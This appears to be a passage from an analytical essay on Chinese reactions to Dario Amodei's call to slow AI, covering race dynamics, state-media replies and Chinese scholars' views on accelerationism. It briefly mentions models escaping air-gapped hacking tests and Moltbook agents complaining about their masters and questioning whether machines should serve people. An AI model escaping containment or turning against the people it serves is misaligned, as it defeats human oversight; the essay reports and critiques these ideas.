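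Amodei's essay asks for both a slowdown and restrictions on China because slowing down uses up the American lead. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and Chinese ones keep going at full speed. If the Americans stop completely, they lose their lead in six months. If they work at half speed, they lose it in twelve. A three-month lead would last half as long in either case. To slow down for longer without falling behind, the Americans must widen their lead or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei thought his restrictions could widen the lead significantly within three to five years if the US government carried them out well, but he expected the dangerous swarm within six to twelve months.

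Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, whose laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo, agreed that AI needed a slower pace or more oversight. Trump called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought their models were dangerous, they could slow down on their own. They could for a while, but companies face the same problem as countries, because a rival that kept working would catch up.

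None of the main Chinese replies dismissed the risk of losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Chinese newspaper's editorial also described losing control of the technology as a danger for all humanity, and argued that excluding China would make it worse. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily, which compared the proposed group of American companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. China Daily wanted China and the United States to cooperate wherever "neither can manage the consequences alone".

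Hu accepted that Amodei sincerely wanted to reduce the risk, but thought he also wanted to hold back Chinese competitors with help from the US government. He argued that geopolitics still shapes AI far more than the reverse, so people should ask what Washington would do with a slowdown. His argument gained some support in November, when the US government restricted remote access to advanced chips, one of the measures Amodei had asked for, while Trump still opposed slowing American AI.

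Hu was less convincing about open models. He called it nonsense to say that they are more likely to get out of control because users can modify them. They may be no more likely to misbehave, but their developers can't recall them if they do.

The commentator She Zongming questioned Amodei's right to act as referee in DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》,但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* ("AI is the *Nine Yin Manual*, but Dario Amodei is no Wang Chongyang"). In a famous martial-arts novel by Jin Yong, fighters kill one another over a manual of deadly techniques until the master Wang Chongyang wins it in a contest. He locks it away and forbids his own pupils to study it. The other schools accept him because of his skill and character, and because he makes no money from the book. She Zongming thinks the fear of advanced AI is well founded, but that a man who sells it cannot take Wang's role. Ramos similarly objects that companies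 profiting from AI should not be the only ones to judge how much risk society takes. Amodei's first step, outside evaluators, partly answers this objection, provided that the companies don't choose the evaluators or limit what they can publish.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lianhe Zaobao that China and the United States both want safety but disagree about how it relates to development and about who writes the rules (*中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义*, "China responds to the AI 'slowdown' argument by advocating multilateralism"). He thought Amodei's measures could be justified on security and intellectual property grounds, but would become a policy of competition if they were judged by whether they slowed China down.

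China's foreign ministry said no single country or company could solve the problem, and called for a framework built by all countries. Such a framework would be fairer than an agreement among American companies, but it would take years, and China has not said how far it would slow its own laboratories in the meantime. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear committed to racing to superintelligence, which makes an early agreement more plausible. Alibaba's plans suggest that China's position could change.

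Sun proposed starting with limited, verifiable risks that neither side wants. For example, both governments could require laboratories to run hacking tests only on machines with no internet connection, and to report any escape within a day. Inspectors could check the first rule by examining the machines. Keeping this agreement for a year would give the two governments some reason to try a limit on training the largest models, but if they could not keep it, nobody should expect them to keep one that slowed their best companies.

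### Two Chinese readings of the Western dispute

Chen Yun believes the Western argument is mainly about what progress is for. She uses the German sociologist Max Weber's distinction between instrumental rationality, the efficient pursuit of any goal, and value rationality, which concerns whether the goal is right. She gives the example of someone who chooses the best-paid job without asking whether the work is legal.

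Chen links each kind of reasoning to a movement in Silicon Valley. "Effective accelerationists" want to develop AI as fast as possible and oppose government regulation. They appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, which says that disorder in a closed system never decreases, and treat the rise of AI as part of the same cosmic process. If machines replace people, they consider it an evolutionary upgrade. Chen calls this social Darwinism across species. Supporters of superalignment, which she regards as a form of humanism, would accept somewhat slower development to make sure a superintelligence keeps human values.

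The physics does not support the accelerationists' conclusion. Disorder will increase whether people build a superintelligence, keep the machines they have or plant trees, so its increase is no reason to choose one over the others.

Chen sees the events at OpenAI in November 2023 as a conflict between the two movements. The board removed Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days with the support of Microsoft and about 95 per cent of the staff. She concludes that pure idealism has difficulty surviving when computing power confers power. Her conclusion is reasonable as a lesson about money, but people do not fit so neatly into her two camps. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two leading superalignment thinkers she names, voted against Altman and then signed the staff letter asking for his return. She counts followers of Musk among the accelerationists, but Musk himself has twice supported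 a slower pace.

She hopes consumers will change the balance, as they once pressed companies to protect workers and the environment. She also wants a global commission to regulate AI. Consumers could refuse a chatbot they distrusted, but they would have little influence over a system that a company used only for its own research.

Chen answers people who dismiss predictions of doom with the example of *The Limits to Growth*. In that 1972 report, the Club of Rome, an international think tank, warned that unlimited growth would lead to collapse in the first half of the twenty-first century. She says people prevented the collapse by listening to the warning. But 24 years of that half-century remain, so it is too early to say that the world escaped. Her reasoning would also count every failed prediction of doom as a successful warning. To show that a warning worked, she would have to identify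 what people did differently because of it.

She is also impressed by Moltbook, a website where AI agents talk to one another and people may only read. She reports that it had more than 1.5 million registered agents by 2 February 2026, and that some complained about their masters or discussed whether machines should serve people for ever. She suggests treating such sites as laboratories for observing AI. They could be useful for that, but the posts may reflect instructions from the agents' owners or the many complaints about bosses in the human writing used to train the models.

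Ji Weidong (2026), a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives the same movement a longer and more political history in *加速主義* ("Accelerationism"). He begins with the British philosopher Nick Land, who argued in the 1990s that technology and capitalism drive each other on until they reach a singularity beyond human understanding. Land later took up the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who wants to replace democracy with a state run like a company under a powerful chief executive. Ji traces their influence through the investor Peter Thiel to people around Trump, and sees effective accelerationism reflected in American policies against regulating AI.

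Ji asks whether this is a new "Washington Consensus". The original was a set of policies, including free trade and privatisation, that institutions in Washington urged on indebted countries from the late 1980s. The institutions had leverage because those countries needed loans. Advanced chips give the US government similar leverage, and Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology fits the comparison. But Chinese companies now offer powerful models for free, so other countries can more easily resist US pressure.

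It is also doubtful that Washington has a consensus. One of Ji's examples is a bill the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. Ji himself notes that American officials began to intervene in April 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model proved alarmingly good at finding weaknesses in software. He names Amodei among the technology leaders joining forces with the state, but the quarrel with the Pentagon shows that this alliance has limits.

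Ji's history makes it hard to treat accelerationism as purely Western. Land moved to Shanghai after leaving his British university in 1998, and Ji thinks Land found his future there, in the skyscrapers, the smart-city projects and the World AI Conference. Land and Yarvin also admired Hong Kong and Singapore for efficient government without much democracy. Left-wing accelerationists want to speed up technology to break down capitalism and serve social change. Readers who learned historical materialism at school would recognise much of that argument.
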